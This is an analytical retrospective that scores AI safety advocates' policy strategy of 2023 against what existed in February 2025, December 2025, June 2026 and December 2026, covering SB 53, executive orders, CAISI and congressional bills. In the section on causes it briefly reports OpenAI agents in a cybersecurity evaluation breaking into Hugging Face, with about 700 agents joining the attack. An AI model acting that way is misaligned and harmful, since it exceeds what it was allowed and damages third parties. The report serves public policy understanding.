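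The charge is weak against anyone who used company promises as a first step towards law. It is stronger against people who were still relying on those promises after mid-2024 to stop a dangerous model, because the evidence was public by then and they could have put more effort into binding rules or a joint commitment. Since either alternative might have failed, the charge is moderate overall. There is too little data on the concentration of talent to conclude more than that the risk was real and that individual researchers often had sensible reasons for adding to it.

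### Early warnings about exaggeration and backlash

Critics also say that advocates overstated the danger of biological weapons and provoked avoidable opposition. There is little written evidence for the first claim, since Leicht's December 2024 essay came after most of the campaigning it criticises and describes the earlier discussions only in retrospect.

Advocates certainly had a better option, which was to tell officials that existing models added little to the risk and that later ones might add much more, and to keep repeating both points. This would have made their message somewhat less urgent but protected them when the reassuring studies appeared. It probably would not have prevented the largest defeats, for which Trump and Newsom gave other reasons. Since the warnings were early but not false, the charge of exaggeration is weak against the warnings themselves and moderate against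 the way some advocates delivered them.

Warnings about backlash are easier to find. Barnett's reader expected lobbying and wanted more advocates for that reason. In June 2024, *Position* repeated a common objection that badly designed rules could keep small firms out of the market and so favour the largest AI companies. By then, an advocate had good reason to expect organised opposition from open-source developers and start-ups.

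Green-Lowe doubts that waiting would have helped. If advocates had warned of catastrophe for years without proposing a law, people would have wondered whether they meant it. If they had kept quiet, people would later have asked why they hid what they knew. He concludes that advocates had no good alternative to attempting something like SB 1047. He also thinks most people can learn in about four hours of training to avoid needless partisan offence, for example by dropping comparisons with global warming and COVID.

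This is a good defence of seeking legislation in 2024 against the charge of provoking backlash, but it does not settle whether SB 1047 was the right bill. A bill limited to disclosure and whistleblower protection might have met less resistance. California did pass a safety law a year later, but nobody can tell how far the fight over SB 1047 helped or hindered it.

### Asking for too little

A final group of critics thinks advocates were too cautious. They argue that 2023 was the best chance anyone would get, because ChatGPT had frightened the public, politicians were still forming their opinions, and companies had far less money at stake than they do now. In their view, advocates who believed AI could kill everyone should have asked for measures that matched that belief, starting with a pause, but many spent the year on reporting rules and promises that would not slow anyone down.

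People argued for stronger policies at the time, including in the 2023 open letter and MIRI's call for a halt. So the charge applies only to the advocates who chose milder policies, and they had heard this argument.

The main defence of the 2023 strategy is that nobody could have secured a pause. The forecasters at the May 2023 workshop thought even American limits on computing capacity, a much weaker measure, were unlikely. House Republicans later ruled out even licensing. Asking for a pause anyway might have made smaller requests look reasonable, but it might also have made every safety advocate look extreme. There is no good evidence on which effect would have been larger.

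In the 2026 debate over Anthropic's loosened policy, the defender of scaling policies went further and argued that a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than a later one. On this view, the models of 2023 posed almost no risk of catastrophe, so a pause would have prevented very little harm, and it would have kept researchers from studying and learning from more capable systems. The defender thought a pause would be more useful at about the capability level where the original scaling policy would have required one.

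The critic on the other side of that debate also thought that a short pause would have been useless in itself, and that a sudden one had never been feasible in 2023. He put the ideal moment to stop at roughly the capabilities he expected in early 2027, and would have supported a short pause before then only because it could make later pauses easier. That benefit could be large, since governments would have practised negotiating a halt and checking that companies obeyed. But the first pause might also have used up political support by stopping a technology that had not yet done much visible damage.

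The critic wanted regulation that would slow AI development gradually, such as legal liability for harm, limits on new data centres, or taxes on chips. He thought advocates had spent too much effort on tests and company policies and should have told politicians plainly about the risk of extinction. The defender replied that attempts to slow AI had made little headway anywhere, while testing and disclosure had begun to enter the law. Both could cite California as evidence. SB 1047 included legal liability and reached the governor's desk, which suggests real support for direct rules, but the governor vetoed it and signed a milder law in 2025.

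Someone can expect very powerful AI and still think that the advocates of 2023 asked for too much. Ball, who considers most regulation premature, told Wiblin that he put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%.

The charge is weak as a complaint about the missing pause, because a pause was not realistically available and would have achieved little by itself. The complaint about candour has moderate force. Advocates who privately feared extinction could have said so more often while still asking for modest rules. Doing so would have been unusually easy to defend in 2023, when the heads of three leading AI companies had just signed a statement on that risk.

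## How the verdict changes between January 2025 and December 2026

The results of the decisions that advocates made in 2023 and 2024 have kept changing, so judging the strategy by its results means choosing a date. February 2025, December 2025, June 2026 and December 2026 are all reasonable choices, and each gives a different score.

A fair comparison of the four dates needs the same scoring rule for each. Each of the six policy bets of 2023 gets 1 point if something that serves its aim was in place on the date, half a point if the only thing in place was weaker than the advocates wanted or had an uncertain future, and nothing otherwise. Bills that have not passed score nothing. Weighting the bets equally is crude, and the points count what exists, regardless of who brought it about.

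By this rule the strategy scored 1.5 out of 6 at the end of February 2025. The American safety institute, the companies' promises and the EU's rules for general-purpose models each earned half a point because they still existed but their futures were in doubt. The other three bets scored nothing. The reporting rule had ended with the 2023 order, which the AGORA database of AI policies now lists as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. California had no safety law, and the Paris summit had shifted its focus to growth.

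### From February to December 2025

The institute's position became clearer in June 2025, when the Commerce Department told the institute, now called CAISI, to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. The institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before release. In September 2025, both companies described ongoing tests with CAISI.

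The biggest threat that year was to state laws. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. AI safety groups had campaigned against it, but Republican governors, state attorneys general and children's organisations had too, so the safety groups can claim only part of the credit.

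This vote left states free to regulate AI, and California did so. On 29 September Governor Newsom signed SB 53, by Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed a year earlier. The new law requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It earns half a point because it is milder than SB 1047.

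New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with wording copied from SB 53, according to *We're in the dumbest timeline*, an issue of Transformer's weekly newsletter on AI policy. She signed a compromise later that month. Trump also signed an executive order against state AI laws that month, which called for the federal government to challenge some of them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 still took effect in January 2026.

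Europe's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, which raises that bet's score to a full point. The strategy's total at the end of 2025 was therefore 3, twice the February figure. The Trump administration still opposed most of what the advocates wanted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the administration's approach as a sharp departure from Biden's, built around winning a race with China.

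### The shelved order and the signed one

The White House kept up its opposition in early 2026. It declared itself "categorically opposed" to a modest transparency bill from a Republican legislator in Utah, its first such intervention since the December order, as Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* reported. In April, Anthropic warned officials that its new model, Mythos, was very good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit.

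By May the White House had drafted an order on testing advanced models before release, and some officials were comparing the plan to an "FDA for AI". The White House invited the heads of AI companies to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". A critic writing that week could have said that the advocates' opponents now had a veto over federal policy.

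Trump signed a revised version of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Under it, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days. Both versions say that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

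According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), some people involved wanted the scheme to be mandatory, but Sacks secured the voluntary version and the shorter window. Olaizola Rosenblat argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that the order laid the basis for a workable system of regulation but failed to require anyone to use it.

In practice, the government was already using much more power than the order gave it. Anthropic took two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive barring foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June the administration let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer model, stayed unavailable. The same day, OpenAI said that only about 20 customers, all approved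 by the administration, would get its new GPT-5.6 Sol. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan's objection that there was no law, process or oversight.

In July, CNBC's sources said the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the latest AI models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, ChinaTechNews' repost of the CNBC story).

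These events are hard to score. Biden's 2023 order gave officials information about new models but no power to stop a release. By June 2026 officials were stopping releases, but companies had no legal duty to report on their models, and the classified test that the June order called for would cover only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control. Half a point for the aim of informing the government before release seems fair, which brings the total at the end of June to 3.5.

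### The Super Intelligence Force and the December bills

The voluntary testing framework that the June order called for was finished in August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released it to the public.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a four-point agreement with Trump on internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president also presented it that way, praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

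Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*), and it adopted its charter later that month. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, which agreed on dates with the six companies in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

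The companies' 2023 promises were also voluntary, so a new set with dates attached is enough for that bet to get a full point. The total on 6 December 2026 is 4.

| Aim of the 2023 bet | Feb 2025 | Dec 2025 | June 2026 | Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal officials learn about powerful models before release | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A federal body tests advanced models | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leading companies make safety promises to the White House | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
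| A state law covers catastrophic risks | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The EU regulates general-purpose models | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| International summits concentrate on safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 6** | **1.5** | **3** | **3.5** | **4** |

The table leaves out three bills in Congress, which are not law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in Transformer on 4 December, compares them. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release. Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

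The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before the companies used them internally. Developers would be liable for certain harms their models caused to third parties. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of this would take 18 months to come into force, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

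None of the three would override stronger state laws. That is a large change from June, when Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden them, in exchange for a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

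The bills could still fail. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Crediting the strategy for SAFE now would be premature, as it would have been to credit it for SB 1047 the week before the veto. But the score could change again soon, because the auditors are due by the end of the month and Democrats take control of Congress in January.

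The verdict depends as much on what is counted as on the date chosen. Someone who counts only general legal duties on developers to tell the federal government about their models would have found one on 19 January 2025 and none on any of the four dates, because no such duty has returned. Someone who cares most about whether officials can in practice hold back a dangerous model would say that the strategy's aims were further advanced in June 2026 than under Biden.

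The strategy's results, measured by the six-part score, more than doubled in 22 months. This increase does not make the choices made in 2023 any better, but it can correct a judge's view of the facts, such as how much of a policy's effect lasts after a new president cancels it.

### What survived from 2023

The institute has survived most clearly, keeping the same kind of agreements with developers when it became CAISI. There is less evidence about whether its staff stayed. The threat of mass dismissals passed in early 2025, but nobody seems to have published how many of the original employees were still there in 2026.

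A second line of influence runs through state law. Wiener wrote SB 53 after losing SB 1047, and both bills used 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order, to help decide which models they covered. New York then borrowed from SB 53. Illinois followed in 2026 with a bipartisan law that Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) calls the strongest in the country. The influence may spread further. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect how other governments regulate AI. Because the bills' authorship and wording are on record, these links show continuity and not just resemblance. The campaign for SB 1047 therefore probably produced something useful even though it failed.

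The link to the June 2026 order is much weaker. Like the 2023 order, it deals with testing powerful models before release, but it selects them by measured cyber capability instead of computing power, and it makes requests of developers where the 2023 order imposed requirements. Its opening section presents the removal of the previous administration's constraints on developers as an achievement. The NSA sets and applies the standard. The order has officials consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, but does not mention CAISI. The new tests are classified, whereas CAISI had spent a year leading unclassified ones.

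The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under that arrangement nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes. It recommends independent assessors, with NIST publishing the criteria for trusted partners. Such a proposal would hardly have been necessary if the advocates' institute had been at the centre of the new system.

The September agreement also resembles the promises that companies made to Biden's White House in 2023. Both are voluntary and rely on testing by outsiders. The negotiators of the new agreement may have started from the 2023 text, or they may have arrived separately at the obvious thing to ask of companies when Congress has passed no law. Without a record of the drafting, the resemblance doesn't show that one was based on the other.

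The December bills are a mixed case. SAFE gives its strongest powers to CAISI by name, so its sponsors clearly built on the institute. The draft that Trahan and Obernolte released in June also included independent audits and whistleblower protection, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. SB 1047 had whistleblower protection too, but many industries have such rules, so a legislator could have taken them from elsewhere.

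A critic who assumed nothing of value would remain from the 2023 work was therefore wrong about the institute and the state bills but right about the reporting rule.

### What caused the return

People often attribute the return of federal oversight to the alarming events of summer 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety (September 2026) reported in *AISN #81* that public attention had surged.

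These events came too late to explain the June order or the negotiated releases. Mythos fits better as the cause, since the Associated Press reported that officials had grown increasingly concerned after Anthropic's warning about the model. Sacks, who had no wish to flatter the company, gave the same account on a podcast. He complained that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "got everyone really worried", but conceded that there was some truth in the warning.

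The incidents and the resignation better explain what happened from September onwards. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressing congressional leaders that month for a vote on their AI bill. The agreement with the six companies followed two weeks later, and the bills followed in December. The order of events doesn't prove that alarm produced them, but it plausibly could have, because a legislator who has seen voters frightened by AI has a reason to act that was missing in 2024.

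It is much harder to see how the 2023 advocacy could have set off the return, because the administration that acted had revoked the 2023 order and spent most of 2025 trying to stop state regulation. Sacks's remark about "doomers" suggests that the May draft contained things safety advocates liked, but an opponent's insult is poor evidence of who wrote the draft.

Earlier advocacy could have mattered indirectly. Anthropic knew what Mythos could do because it tested for dangerous capabilities, a practice that companies' 2023 promises had helped to spread. When officials became worried, they had an institute with trained testers and working relationships with the companies. Legislators who wanted a bill in the autumn had several years of drafts to borrow from. Each of these probably made the response quicker or better, but it isn't clear that any of them was necessary. The NSA has its own reasons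 to care about a model that can break into computers, and Anthropic would have had commercial reasons to study one.

How much credit the 2023 work deserves for a federal response depends on how likely that response was without it. Suppose some federal response by December 2026 had a 90% chance of happening with the work and would have had an 80% chance without it. The work then deserves credit for 10 of those 90 percentage points, or about a ninth of the result. If the chance without it was only 45%, the credit rises to half. These numbers are invented, but the first pair seems closer to the truth for whether any federal response happened at all. The work's share may be larger for the details, such as CAISI's place in the SAFE bill.

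The 2023 work may also have done some harm. If Biden's order made AI safety look like a Democratic cause, it gave Trump's allies an easy way to attack the May draft. The draft returned within about two weeks with its testing window cut to a third of the original length. The technology companies might have fought it just as hard without Biden's order, so the advocates are to blame for at most some of that loss.

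The reasons oversight returned also support Barnett's November 2023 argument that governments would regulate AI more as it became more powerful, whatever advocates did. An unfriendly administration began testing models once one of them seemed usable as a weapon. Because oversight returned within a year and a half, the reversal of January 2025 looks less damaging and the victories of 2023 look less important.

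### Leicht's expectations, two years on

In December 2024, Leicht expected later opportunities to favour existing institutions, and expected the opposition to be better organised. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score, but both expectations are clear enough to check.

The first was half right. When the opportunity came, officials did turn to existing institutions, but in June 2026 they gave the main role to the NSA, which is more than 70 years old and which the AI safety movement did nothing to build. An intelligence chief leads the Super Intelligence Force. CAISI did well in the SAFE bill and was already reviewing models in May, so in a decade it may look like the advocates' best investment. On the evidence available in December 2026, having an institute ready secured it a part in the response, but a smaller one than Leicht had hoped for.

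He was right that the opposition would be stronger. It got the May ceremony cancelled overnight, cut the testing window by two-thirds and kept the scheme voluntary. But he had pictured open-source supporters and newer companies who had met while fighting California's SB 1047. Instead, two of the richest men in technology and a former White House official stopped the May draft, and they did not need experience from the California fight to reach the president by phone.

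The opponents of regulation were strong but did not always succeed. They lost the Senate vote of July 2025 by 98 votes and failed to prevent the Illinois law. In May 2026 Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* described a year in which they had disrupted executive orders, pushed for a sweeping ban on state laws and stalled a federal framework. By December, the leading bills in Congress were stricter than the draft from six months earlier and no longer overrode stronger state laws. Blocking moderate rules may have led to demands for tougher ones, although the summer's incidents would also explain much of the shift.

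### Who can claim the return

If we judge wins and losses by the same standard, the return counts in an advocate's favour only if she predicted something like it or built something meant for it.

Barnett has the best claim to having forecast events correctly. He predicted that the United States would adopt rules with tests for deception by 2035. That prediction is still open, since the tests in the June order cover only cyber capabilities and the bills have not passed, but events have moved in the direction he expected. This does little for the advocates' reputation, because he thought regulation would come without them.

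People who built the institute, trained its testers or negotiated its agreements with companies can claim to have prepared, because their work would be useful whenever officials became worried, and it was still in place when they did. Supporters of the reporting rule have a weaker claim, because the rule disappeared and the new system works differently. MIRI has wanted limits on the pace of AI development since early 2024, and SAFE is the first bill to address that directly. But the bill is a draft, and MIRI had said its own efforts would very probably fail.

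The same standard applies to critics. In February 2025, it was a fact that the advocates had lost the 2023 order, but any claim that federal AI oversight was finished for the rest of Trump's term was a forecast, and it proved wrong within 16 months.
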